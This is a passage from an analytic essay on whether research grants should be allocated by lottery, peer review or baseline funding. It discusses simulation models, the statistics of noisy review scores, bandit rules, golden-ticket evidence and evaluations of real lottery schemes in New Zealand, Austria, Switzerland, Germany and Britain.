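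However, differences in ability do not necessarily make a lottery better than baseline funding. Sakamoto suggests that modellers could represent these differences by letting some researchers finish more projects per unit of money. Putting this into the formula, with p = 0.6 and no competitive grants, gives an average stay under baseline funding of 4.4 steps for a researcher who works at half the normal speed and 62 steps for one who works at twice the normal speed. Under the lottery, the averages are almost the same, at 2.9 and 3.1 steps. Baseline funding retains productive researchers because they rarely have two idle steps in a row.

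This selection depends only on the number of finished projects, so it would also protect researchers who quickly produce worthless results. Sakamoto proposes some quality control, such as checking proposals before funding them, or raising standards in training and hiring. Checking proposals would bring back a little of the peer review that baseline funding avoids. Hiring standards matter more under baseline funding than under a competition, because everyone who meets them keeps receiving money.

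### Does the landscape have to be smooth?

Hill-climbing works only if similar projects tend to have similar values. Otherwise, a good result would not indicate where to look next. Alexander and colleagues use a different kind of landscape to argue that landscape models assume too much about this similarity.

On their landscape, a scientist accepts or rejects each of N propositions, from broad theories to details of laboratory technique. Each belief adds to the value of the scientist's approach by an amount that also depends on K other beliefs. If K is zero, the scientist can improve one belief at a time, but when K is large, changing one belief alters the value of many others, so a small change of method can make an approach much better or much worse. Biologists call this an NK landscape and use it to study how genes interact.

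Each simulated scientist reversed one random belief at a time and kept the change if the value of the whole approach rose. In some simulations, when a change helped one scientist, all the others copied it. With random contributions, copying made almost no difference. For 48 propositions with K = 16, the average value reached was 0.66 with or without it. Alexander and colleagues then made neighbouring beliefs contribute in similar ways. For 96 propositions with K = 8, copying raised the average value from 0.90 to 0.93 and cut the average number of steps from 995 to 253. They concluded that learning from others helps only on some landscapes, and that the shape of the real landscape may be unknowable.

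Sakamoto replies that an innovative result is often followed by a chain of publications along similar lines. On a very rugged landscape such chains should not occur, because a slight change to a useful approach would make it useless. This is a reasonable argument against extreme ruggedness but weaker evidence for smooth hills. Researchers also follow fashion, money and familiar techniques, so a long series of papers on one theme does not prove that each was valuable. Sakamoto's own landscape is very smooth, with random bumps at most a thirtieth of the height of a hill.

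Sakamoto correctly adds that the formula for τ does not depend on the landscape's shape, size or dimensions, and this is the most general result in the article. But the formula only measures how long researchers stay, and staying is useful only if further work can lead them to better projects. On a completely random landscape, a researcher who has finished ten projects is no closer to a valuable one than a newcomer on fresh ground. Baseline funding would still keep researchers for longer, but it would lose much of its advantage. The case for it therefore depends on a landscape smooth enough for experience to help, with valleys wide enough to take time to cross.

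### Evidence from block grants

Governments already combine block grants with competitive grants in different proportions, so their results can roughly test the model's competitive share. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* summarises several such comparisons. Across 17 countries, those with a larger share of competitive funding tended to have a smaller rise in highly cited publications for each increase in funding (correlation −0.3). A comparison of eight countries was less clear. The United Kingdom, with strong competition, was efficient but had not improved. Denmark was almost as efficient with less competition, and Sweden had improved with relatively little competition.

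A Japanese study compared the novelty of papers from the two kinds of funding. Papers funded by competitive grants were more novel overall, especially among senior and high-status researchers, but they were less novel among early-career and lower-status researchers. This fits the idea that people with secure reputations can safely propose unusual work, while others need steady money before they take risks. But none of these studies can establish cause and effect, since countries and researchers differ in many ways besides their funding.

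Block grants are also an imperfect example of baseline funding. A government may set their size by a national research assessment, and a university may make its staff compete for the money, so a researcher in a department funded by block grants may not receive a fixed allowance. None of the comparisons involves a lottery, so they can inform how much money to distribute by competition, but not what to do with the rest.

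### Later simulations

No landscape model from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between a lottery and baseline funding. The closest later work is *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which language models play the researchers, reviewers and funding panels. Each researcher has a budget that research uses up and grants replenish. University researchers compete for those grants, and anyone whose budget runs out leaves.

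Jin and colleagues compared three kinds of researcher over ten years. "Exploiters" continue their earlier work, "cautious explorers" often move to nearby topics, and "explorers" prefer distant ones. All three began with the same funding and reputation. Explorers had 29.8 per cent of their papers accepted, against 37.2 per cent for cautious explorers and 39.2 per cent for exploiters. By the tenth year, 41 per cent of the explorers were still active, compared with about 53 per cent of the other two groups. The explorers fell behind even though the funding panels did not explicitly penalise researchers for changing topic.

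Communities made up mostly of explorers covered more topics at first, but they lost so many people that their research over the ten years was less diverse than that of communities made up mostly of cautious explorers. Jin and colleagues recommend that policies to encourage exploration also help exploratory researchers to stay. The result supports Sakamoto's point that high turnover can destroy the variety a funder wants. The study does not test baseline funding, because the reported comparison of strategies includes neither equal allowances nor a lottery. Its findings also depend on how faithfully language models imitate scientists and panels.

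*Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (2024) also uses simulation to compare different kinds of lottery with ordinary peer review. Lotteries with little randomness, such as those that only break ties, hardly differed from peer review in how they balanced choosing the best proposals against fairness. When some highly rated proposals skipped the draw, the results varied markedly with the rules for skipping it. Sakamoto's lottery draws from all 20 researchers regardless of their work, so its poor performance in closed disciplines is not direct evidence against a lottery that only breaks ties.

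## Does the random draw itself help, or only the variety it brings?

Most of the lottery's advantage in Avin's simulations seems to come from the unfamiliar projects it funds, and a funder can support such projects without drawing lots. The draw also ignores whatever reviewers know. Avin's book chapter, *Funding Science by Lottery* (2015), acknowledges the objection that random funding would lower the expected return by sending money to less deserving projects, but replies that randomness can counteract reviewers' bias towards the familiar. This is a good reply when reviewers are biased, though it is weaker if the funder can correct for that bias.

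### What an unreliable score is worth

Suppose that a project's score is its true value plus a random error that averages zero, and that both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the project's value is then

expected value = average + r × (score − average)

where r, the reliability, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between projects. If half of the variance is noise, r is 0.5. A project that scores two units above average then has an expected value one unit above average, while a project drawn at random has an expected value equal to the average.

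The winning project will usually disappoint the funder, because its score is too high for its merit. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. But this is no reason to fund a different project, because all the others have lower expected values.

For a funder that can support a fifth of its applicants, the same assumptions give the average value of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average applicant:

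| Reliability r | Fund the top fifth by score | Draw lots among the top two fifths | Draw lots among everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |

Choosing projects by score gives clearly better results than a lottery, even when the scores are nine tenths noise. The partial lottery in the third column loses about three tenths of the gain from review at every level of reliability. It would lose nothing only if scores carried no information about which of the best two fifths of proposals were better. The weak link between scores and results among the best NIH applications suggests that some real competitions come close to this.

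The highest score can be a poor guide when some scores are more reliable than others. If a familiar project scores 1.5 above average with a reliability of 0.8, its expected value is 1.2 above average. An unfamiliar project that scores 2 above average with a reliability of 0.3 has an expected value only 0.6 above average. The funder should choose the first project, and can do so by discounting each score according to its reliability. Among high scorers, this correction favours familiar work.

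If some projects' scores are less reliable than others', a lottery can do better than funding the top-scoring project, even when no reviewer is biased. For example, if 99 projects are worth 0 and one is worth 0.1, and scores for the 99 are slightly noisier (a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1), the good project gets the top score about 0.7 per cent of the time. A lottery would pick it 1 per cent of the time, but this raises the average value of the funded project by only 0.0003.

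### Correcting a bias instead of drawing lots

The case for a lottery is stronger when reviewers are biased than when their scores are noisy. Suppose a funder must choose between a familiar project worth 50 and a novel one worth 60, and reviewers mark the novel one down by 15. The novel project scores 45, so the funder picks the familiar one and gets 50. A coin flip would yield 55 on average. If the funder instead adds the 15 points back, it funds the novel project and gets 60.

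In this example the novel project is the better one. If the values are the other way round, the biased reviewers make the right choice:

| True values | Novel project's score | Biased review | Coin flip | Corrected review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 50, novel 60 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Familiar 60, novel 50 | 35 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Average of the two cases | | 55 | 55 | 60 |

If the two cases are equally common, biased review does as well as the coin flip. A lottery does better only if reviewers reject enough good novel projects to outweigh the bad ones they reject. The correction need not be precise, since adding anything between 5 and 25 points to the novel project's score leads to the right choice in both cases.

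The funder may be wrong about the bias, however. Most of the evidence for it comes from one experiment, and the researchers who ran it conceded that the low scores for novel work might be accurate. If the novel project really is worth 45, review yields 50, a coin flip 47.5, and a 15-point correction 45. The coin flip now loses less than the mistaken correction, and a lottery protects a cautious funder from the worse mistake. But its expected result is always halfway between those of the other two policies, so one of them is always at least as good. With these numbers, the funder should correct the scores if it thinks the chance of a real bias is above one in three, and otherwise leave them alone.

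Shaw (2024), a philosopher of science, takes a similar view of inequality between scientists. Shaw argues that programmes directing money to scientists whom other schemes usually leave out are more fruitful than relying on lotteries or trying to remove bias from peer review. Shaw would still combine such programmes with lotteries and considers the right balance an open question.

### Where *triage* gets its advantage

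The first worked example does not count against *triage*, which wastes no information because it draws lots only among proposals that reviewers know nothing about. But since the simulated newcomers start at random points, the funder could take these invisible proposals in order of arrival and do just as well on average. In the round worked by hand earlier, for example, the draw between D and E added nothing to their projects' average value. The gain over peer review comes from reserving half of the grants for invisible proposals.

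None of Avin's five rules explores deliberately without using chance. To isolate the effect of the draw, a modeller could keep the reserved half but give it to the invisible proposals farthest from all earlier projects. This might do better than *triage*, since random winners sometimes land close together and reveal the same part of the landscape twice. But the funder would have to measure distance, and Avin doubted that real funders could measure diversity well enough.

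Real reviewers also know something about unfamiliar proposals. Early in a simulation on a 100 by 100 grid, *triage* chooses about five winners from 36 invisible newcomers. If reviewers could score those projects with a reliability of only 0.1, and the projects' values followed a bell curve, the five highest scorers would be worth about half a standard deviation more on average than five drawn at random.

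A reserved budget also removes some of the bias. If reviewers take 15 points off every unfamiliar project, they still rank unfamiliar projects correctly against one another, and the bias does harm only when those projects compete with familiar ones. A funder could set money aside for unfamiliar projects and let reviewers allocate it, as some agencies do with their high-risk programmes. But reviewers may mark down the strangest projects most and spend the reserved money on the least unusual ones. A draw would then be better if that bias did enough harm to outweigh the benefit of the reviewers' knowledge.

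### Are there many projects that nobody can judge?

*triage* is useful only if reviewers have little information about many good projects, and Bedessem doubts that they do. He distinguishes two arguments for lotteries. The "explorer" argument is that some projects are too new for anyone to assess, and the "equally-good" argument is that many projects have the same merit as far as anyone can tell. Both assume that a funder has no better way to compare the projects.

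Bedessem answers them with an idea from the philosopher Hasok Chang, who describes science as a system of practices in which each activity has its own aim and also contributes to wider ones. A chemist strikes a match to light a burner, lights the burner to run an experiment, and runs the experiment in search of a therapy. One activity can also belong to several systems. A technique for purifying the proteins of a virus may help both people who study how viruses replicate and people who want a vaccine against a bacterium. Bedessem thinks a project's interest depends on such connections, so a funder can compare two projects by counting the aims they would serve, even if the projects are new or look equally good.

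The same argument counts against ordinary peer review, because a small panel from one discipline will miss a project's uses elsewhere. Bedessem suggests a vote among all researchers, and possibly citizens or their representatives. Each voter would list the projects they want to fund within the total budget, and the projects on the most lists would receive funding.

A vote would draw on more knowledge than a panel, but it could be worse for minority approaches. In Gillies's example, one researcher in ten favours such an approach. If the budget covers a fifth of the projects, each voter can list about a fifth of them, so the average project gets support from 20 per cent of voters. A project that only the minority supports gets 10 per cent and loses. Two referees might both happen to be sympathetic to it, but a large electorate removes that chance. Bedessem accepts that some rare subjects might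 disappear if their supporters cannot convince others of their value, which a defender of lotteries would see as the error they want to prevent.

Knowing a project's connections also isn't enough to judge its worth. In the 1970s, biologists could have seen that a virus causing cervical cancer would matter to vaccine research and still have disagreed about whether to look for a herpes virus or a papillomavirus. Bedessem presents his argument as mainly theoretical. If it succeeds, it shows that better comparisons are possible in principle, but he doesn't claim to have a working system for making them.

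### Lotteries against weak opponents

When a lottery wins in a simulation, we learn only that it beat the rules it was compared with. In 2010, for example, Alessandro Pluchino and two colleagues published a model of promotions in a company where success in one job did not predict success in the next. They found that random promotion worked better than promoting the best employees.

The result makes sense if each employee's performance is like the roll of a die and a promotion is like a new roll. Promoting someone who shows a six then loses 2.5 points on average, promoting someone who shows a one gains 2.5, and promoting someone at random changes nothing on average. Pluchino and colleagues accordingly found that promoting the worst employees in this company beat both promoting the best and promoting at random. Their follow-up paper the next year compared random promotion only with promoting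 the best, which made the lottery look much better than it was.

Avin's work is more careful than this, because *best_visible* resembles what many funders do and he tested how his results depended on the reviewers' vision range. But his rules for selecting projects are all based only on the current round, and none of them chooses a project for what it would teach the funder. A lottery spreads grants over different hills only by chance, so a rule designed to spread them might work even better.

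A 2016 study of physicists' careers by Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Supporters of lotteries sometimes quote this result without the study's other main finding, that some scientists' papers tend to be more highly cited than others' throughout their careers. Avin's model leaves out these differences, but they mean that a funder that wants citations could learn something from applicants' records.

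Still, a lottery may be hard to improve on in practice. To calculate the best spread of grants, a funder has to know what other funders will support and how each result would change the value of later projects. If it takes ten years to learn whether a project succeeded, or if experts disagree about what success would mean, the calculation may not be worth the effort. The funder can then use a lottery as a benchmark. If the lottery does better than the funder's current rule, the funder can look for the reason and try to design a third rule that keeps the advantage without losing information as the lottery does.

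### Should a funder screen proposals before the draw?

Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, rejects any review before the draw. He expects hurried reviewers to mistake unorthodox proposals for poor ones, so screening would bring back the bias the lottery was meant to remove. He cites Veugelers and colleagues, who found a major penalty for risky proposals in the European Research Council's starting grants. One explanation they gave was the first stage of review, where panel members go through many short summaries and CVs.

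Roumbanis proposes changing much more than the selection method. Universities would receive 60 to 70 per cent of government research money as block grants, compared with about 44 per cent in Sweden in 2019. A lottery would distribute the rest, mainly to less established researchers. Researchers would not write proposals. A computer would check simple facts, such as whether they have a doctorate, and winners could not enter again for two or three years.

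He illustrates the scheme with two Nobel laureates. In 1982 Daniel Shechtman saw a symmetry in a metal alloy that crystallographers thought impossible. The head of the American laboratory he was visiting gave him a basic textbook to read and then told him to leave the group. Shechtman could carry on because he had a permanent post in Israel. The biochemist Katalin Karikó had no such protection. She began work on messenger RNA at the University of Pennsylvania in 1989, submitted more than 20 unsuccessful grant proposals and lost her faculty position. Her later work with the immunologist Drew Weissman led to the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19.

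Shechtman's case supports secure jobs, which don't require a lottery. Karikó's supports the lottery more directly. If she had entered a yearly draw for six years, with a one in five chance each time, she would have had a 74 per cent chance of at least one grant. But every other entrant would have had the same chance, so the value of the lottery depends on how many researchers like her are in the pool, and we can't learn that from a case chosen with hindsight. A guaranteed allowance would have helped her more reliably than a draw, as long as she still qualified for it after losing her post. Roumbanis's scheme lets universities decide who qualifies. He admits that this gives more responsibility to those who hire researchers, who have biases too.

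Louis Larue, a philosopher at Aalborg University, argues for screening proposals before drawing lots. His article *Funding Research Randomly* (Journal of Applied Philosophy, February 2026), which he summarises on the blog Justice Everywhere, compares ordinary peer review, a pure lottery and a modified lottery, in which reviewers remove only the proposals below a minimum standard. He judges each procedure by how well it selects the best applications and by its cost, impartiality and fairness. None is best on every criterion, but he thinks the modified lottery offers the best balance.

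Larue argues that a funder should pay for review up to the point where reviewers can no longer tell proposals apart. Reviewers can screen out the weakest proposals, and the prospect of review gives applicants a reason to write serious ones. Larue accepts that screening will let in some bias, but bias has less influence on a screen than on a full ranking. In the earlier example, reviewers gave the novel project 45 points instead of 60. It lost to a familiar project worth 50 in a ranking, but it would pass a screen with a minimum of 30. A low minimum therefore answers much of Roumbanis's objection, though the objection still holds for projects that reviewers consider worthless.

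Larue adopts the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness, that people should receive a good in proportion to the strength of their claim to it. He measures an applicant's claim by how likely their research is to produce the best science. A pure lottery ignores differences in the strength of claims, while a full ranking separates applicants by differences that reviewers cannot detect. Gildenhuys, in *Lotteries make science fairer* (2020), considers the whole institution of science instead of the single decision. He finds lotteries and peer review equally fair as ways of awarding grants, but thinks lotteries spread the benefits of being a scientist more evenly. If that is the aim, equal grants for everyone would achieve it more fully.

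Like the simulations, Larue's comparison of three procedures includes none that corrects scores for bias or reserves money for unfamiliar work. His case for the draw is strongest when reviewers have no more useful information for choosing between proposals. If their scores still help distinguish better proposals among those above the bar, as in the table of reliabilities, the draw lowers the quality of the funded proposals somewhat, and the funder has to decide whether the savings and the reduction in bias justify that loss.

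### Paying for uncertainty

Statisticians study the choice between exploring and exploiting through the "multi-armed bandit", a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. One standard rule, called UCB1, gives every machine an index and plays the one with the highest:

index = average payout so far + √(2 ln n / m)

Here n is the total number of plays and m is the number of plays on that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a machine the gambler has hardly tried and shrinks as the gambler plays that machine more.

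A funder could treat areas of research as machines and grade the result of each grant from 0 to 1. Suppose it has made 40 grants in area X, with an average result of 0.60, and five in area Y, with an average of 0.45. The UCB1 indices are 1.04 for X and 1.68 for Y, so Y gets the next grant. Y has the higher index despite its lower average because the funder knows less about it. A funder that compared only past averages would choose X, and a lottery between the two areas would choose each one half the time.

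In its standard form, the rule explores too much for most grant programmes. If Y's average stayed at 0.45, the funder would make 18 more grants there before returning to X, which is reasonable for slot machines but slow and expensive for five-year projects. A smaller bonus would reduce the problem. UCB1 is also designed for average payouts that stay the same, whereas in Avin's model finished projects lose their value and discoveries add new hills to the landscape. The funder also has to decide which projects belong to the same area, because it rarely funds the same project twice.

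Some bandit rules do use chance. In Thompson sampling, the funder draws one plausible value for each area from its current beliefs and funds the area with the highest value. Areas that look better are funded more often, but uncertain ones are still funded sometimes. The random draws help when a funder awards many grants before any results arrive. UCB1 would send all of these grants to one area if it updated its counts only when projects finished, while repeated draws spread them out. A funder could get a similar spread without chance by updating the counts when it awards the grants.

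### Golden tickets and runners-up

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The idea is that a panel's average can hide what a single enthusiastic reviewer knows. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, traces the practice to Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation that has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a decisive vote since 2017. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials in its 2027 budget request.

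Such a ticket could help the minority approaches that concern Gillies. If one researcher in ten favours an approach, a panel of two randomly chosen referees has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of ten has a 65 per cent chance. Reviewers would often have an unfunded proposal to use the ticket on. In data from one Swiss funding call, Wang found that 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line.

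To test whether lone support predicts success, Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, because it publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The data covered 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, though the main analysis left out the 2020 conference. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and, under each rule, selected a number equal to 10 per cent of that year's accepted papers. Wang then compared the selected papers' citations over two years with those expected from a lottery among all the rejected papers.

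| Rule | Papers it puts first | Gain over a lottery, in citation percentiles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest score | Best single review | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | Most disagreement | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | One score far above the others | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The runners-up, the rejected papers with the best average scores, did best. They finished 7.75 percentile points ahead of the papers with minority support, which did about as well as a random draw. When Wang selected fewer papers, their lead over the lottery grew, reaching 10.69 points at a tenth of the original number. This supports the first worked example with real data. The scores that led to rejection still contained useful information, which a lottery among all the rejected papers would have ignored.

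The comparison is weaker evidence against golden tickets than the title suggests. Wang measured minority support as the difference between a paper's two highest scores, after removing the part predictable from the panel's average. The rule therefore ignores most of what the average reveals about quality, and much of the 7.75-point gap reflects the value of that average. A real reviewer could use a ticket on a proposal that had also impressed the others. Wang tested lone support more fairly by comparing pairs of papers from the same year, with the same average and number of reviewers, in which only one paper had a score above the estimated acceptance line. Among 698 pairs with known citations, the papers with a supporter were 0.17 points ahead, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. A lone supporter's score probably added little, if anything, to what the average already showed.

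The scores also cannot show what a reviewer would do with only one ticket. Reviewers might save it for a proposal they know unusually well, using knowledge that their scores do not reflect. The reviewers were also scoring finished papers, which are easier to judge than research plans. Wang could find citation records for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. Wang also compared average citations, but supporters of golden tickets hope for a few exceptional successes, and a rule could lead to more of those even if its average were ordinary.

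There is less evidence from actual grants. Wang describes a natural experiment at the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which used extra government money to fund 165 projects below its usual funding cutoff. Per dollar, their citation impact did not differ detectably from that of 458 projects above the cutoff. Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency whose programme directors choose the projects. They favoured proposals that divided reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. The first result supports funding runners-up and the second supports giving individuals some discretion, but neither study compared its method with a lottery.

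Funding runners-up does little for exploration if reviewers are biased against unfamiliar work, because the same bias will affect which proposals rank just below the funding line. Two years of citations may not reveal the loss, since unusual work can take longer to attract readers. A funder could test this by splitting a reserved budget between runners-up, reviewers' tickets and a random draw from the same rejected proposals, then following all three groups long enough to detect late successes. Even if the random group performed worst, it would show how much the reviewers' choices had added.

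## What have real grant lotteries changed?

After several funders began using lotteries, women or researchers from ethnic minorities won a larger share of the grants, and most applicants who answered a survey in New Zealand accepted the method. No study has shown that a lottery leads to better research than peer review. Nearly all existing schemes differ from the lotteries in Avin's simulations because reviewers remove the proposals they doubt before the draw.

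### Where funders put the draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced its Explorer Grants in 2013. Each pays NZ$150,000 (about £70,000) over three years. Reviewers answer yes or no to whether the research is potentially transformative and whether the proposal is exploratory but viable, according to *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025). A proposal enters the draw if most reviewers answer yes to both questions. Two more schemes followed in 2017: the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants in Germany and the Seed Projects of a New Zealand technology programme. Avin notes that all three aim to encourage novel ideas.

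The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a longer procedure in its 1000 Ideas programme, which offers up to €175,000 for two years of unusually risky basic research. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Two members of the fund's board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. The jury then meets, recommends some proposals for immediate funding and declares others "worthy of funding". Using sealed letters, the board draws about as many winners from the "worthy" group as the jury recommended for immediate funding. Funded applicants never learn whether they were chosen by the jury or by lot.

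The British Academy has been trialling a lottery since 2022 for its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 and support the humanities and social sciences. Every proposal that passes a quality threshold enters the draw. The Academy wanted to save work for assessors and applicants, reduce unconscious bias and simplify the process. It has extended the trial to 2028.

The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which funds new approaches to teaching, held the lottery before peer review in one of its schemes, instead of after it as is usual. According to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'*, applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation checked their eligibility and drew 500 of them at random to write full proposals for peer review.

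In 2007 the economist Elise Brezis proposed that funders draw lots where reviewers disagree. Under her "focal randomisation", a funder accepts the projects that all reviewers rank at the top and rejects those that all consider worthless.

| Scheme | What reviewers decide before the draw | What enters the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer Grants, New Zealand | Whether a proposal meets two criteria | All proposals that meet them |
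| "Experiment!", Volkswagen Foundation | A jury picks some winners itself | Other proposals of sufficient quality |
| 1000 Ideas, Austria | A jury picks about half of the winners | Other proposals it finds worthy |
| Fellowships, Switzerland | A panel ranks the proposals | Proposals close to the funding line |
| Small Research Grants, British Academy | Whether a proposal passes a threshold | All proposals that pass |
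| Teaching innovation, Germany | Nothing, because review comes later | All eligible outlines |
| Focal randomisation (Brezis's proposal) | Which projects they agree about | Projects they disagree about |

The Austrian fund puts proposals whose scores are more than two points apart in a separate group. A proposal scored 5 and 2 goes into this group, while one scored 4 and 3 does not, although both average 3.5. Brezis would enter the first proposal in a draw, but the fund only invites a jury member to volunteer to review it.

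None of these is a pure lottery. *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* sorts selection methods into five types, from ordinary peer review to a full lottery without reviewers, and reports no known case of a funder using a full lottery.

### The Swiss ranking, step by step

The Swiss National Science Foundation introduced a draw for fellowships that send researchers abroad soon after their doctorate. The difficulty is deciding which proposals are close enough to the funding line to enter it. Average scores near the line often differ by very little. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, quote an estimate that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers for each proposal to detect small differences reliably. They therefore developed a ranking that includes the uncertainty:

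1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding).
2. A statistical model treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and a random error. A low score from a reviewer who marks everyone down therefore counts for less.
3. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal, with probabilities, instead of a single figure. From these, the funder calculates the chance that each proposal is at least as good as each of its rivals.
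4. Those chances give each proposal an expected rank:

   expected rank of i = 1 + the sum, over all rivals k, of the probability that k is at least as good as i

5. The funder counts down the ranking until the money runs out. The expected rank of the last proposal it can afford is the provisional funding line.
6. Each proposal also has a 50 per cent credible interval, a range that contains its true rank with a probability of one half. Proposals whose intervals include the line enter the draw. The funder supports those clearly above it and rejects those clearly below.

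Suppose that a funder has two grants for proposals A, B and C. A is better than B with a probability of 0.9 and better than C with the same probability, and B is better than C with a probability of 0.6. The expected ranks are then

A: 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2

B: 1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.3

C: 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5

The line is at 2.3, the expected rank of B. A is almost certainly first, so its interval does not reach the line and it wins a grant outright. The intervals for B and C both run from second to third place, so the funder draws lots between them for the other grant. A ranking by averages would have given that grant to B, which has only a 60 per cent chance of being better than C.

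Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent interval a political choice, made to keep the draw small. A 95 per cent interval would put many more proposals into the draw.

They tried the method on the fellowship call of February 2020, which had 181 applicants. Two referees had already sorted the proposals into "fund", "discuss" and "reject", which left 79 for five panels to discuss. There was money for 32 of those. Individual panel members agreed only moderately, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the panels had 14 to 29 members, and averaging their scores removes much of the noise. If 14 people score every proposal and their agreement is 0.33, as in the humanities panel, the reliability of the average is about 0.87. Such a panel can rank most of its proposals consistently, so a draw should decide only the closest cases.

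### The Austrian evaluation

The newest evaluation of a grant lottery covers 1000 Ideas, which made 107 awards from 1,135 applications between 2020 and 2025. Vingre and colleagues carried it out for the fund. They surveyed 102 award holders (62 per cent replied) and 848 unsuccessful applicants (29 per cent replied). They also held 15 interviews and compared the publications of funded and unfunded applicants.

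Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that, compared with the fund's conventional grants, an applicant's earlier citations mattered less for success and signs of novelty in earlier publications mattered more. A draw can reduce the influence of citations, because every proposal in it has the same chance, but for the same reason it can't favour novelty. The preference for novel researchers must have come from the reviewers who chose the pool, or from luck in a small sample. The reviewers also did not see applicants' names, which would weaken the influence of past citations even without a lottery. Vingre and colleagues call the evidence on the lottery indicative, since few proposals reached the draw.

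They also report that results varied more, as one would expect of risky research. Their measure is the standard deviation of citation impact, adjusted for field and for each researcher's usual level:

| | 1000 Ideas | Conventional project grants |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 3.01 | 2.45 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.97 | 2.52 |

The difference between the programmes is statistically significant for funded applicants but not for unfunded ones, and Vingre and colleagues conclude that the funding causes the wider spread. But 1000 Ideas may instead attract researchers whose results vary more. In the table, the difference between the programmes is nearly as large for unfunded applicants as for funded ones, and within 1000 Ideas the winners hardly differ from the losers.

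The evidence on novelty is somewhat stronger. After the award, funded researchers' publications combined distant fields in new ways more often than those of unfunded applicants. Vingre and colleagues treat this as an effect of the grant and adjust for differences between the groups before the award. But most unfunded applicants were rejected by reviewers, so the comparison is not randomised. On average, the funded projects did not gain more short-term citations than conventional ones.

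Some of the projects failed, unlike those in Avin's model. In the survey, 21 per cent of award holders said that their original approach had failed, 34 per cent said that it had not, and 45 per cent were still working. Excluding those still working, the failure rate was 38 per cent. Nearly two thirds of award holders reported valuable insights even when their first hypotheses were wrong.

Gillies expected a lottery to free applicants to propose what they believed in. The Austrian survey offers little support for this, because only 60 per cent of award holders and 48 per cent of unsuccessful applicants knew about the draw when they applied. Vingre and colleagues conclude that neither the draw nor the anonymity fundamentally changed how applicants behaved. The FWF plans to keep the programme separate from its other grants and to keep the option of a draw.

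### Who wins, and whether they think it fair

The German teaching scheme has the clearest published figures on women. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues compared the scheme's results before and after it added a draw and shortened the first application. They found that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, and estimated that application costs also fell. The scheme made both changes at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

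The British Academy reports more ethnic and institutional diversity among both applicants and winners. Before the trial, researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*. A draw tends to close such a gap if the gap arises when choosing among applications that have passed the quality threshold. The draw cannot directly change who applies, though some people may apply because they expect fairer treatment.

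Women submitted one in six of the Volkswagen Foundation's successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, the same as their share of applications. In *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, Simon (2025) examines whether the foundation's lottery also helped postdoctoral researchers and risky projects.

These are all comparisons over time, so other changes at the funder or in the research community may explain part of the difference. A draw can remove only bias that would have entered after screening. Suppose 100 men and 100 women submit equally good proposals, and a biased panel approves 50 of the men's and 40 of the women's. A draw among the approved proposals would give women 44 per cent of the grants on average, instead of half. Women would probably do worse if the same panel also ranked those 90 proposals.

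Avin's fairness argument is that a panel's decisions about middling proposals are already close to random but look like considered judgements. A formal draw would make the chance visible to applicants and take those decisions away from reviewers, so rejected applicants would have less reason to read the outcome as a verdict on their work. The British Academy's chief executive said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that rejected applicants have accepted the outcome more readily since the academy introduced its lottery.

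*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), the best-known survey of opinion, asked people who had applied to New Zealand's Health Research Council between 2013 and 2019. Of those who replied, 63 per cent found a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. For other grants, 40 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Support was higher among people who had won. Many respondents wanted the funder to exclude ineligible proposals and fund the outstanding ones first, so that the draw would cover only equally good proposals. Winners of the Volkswagen Foundation's grants overwhelmingly believed that the draw reduced bias, but Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial* adds that the views of unsuccessful applicants were unclear.

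### Has anyone measured the science?

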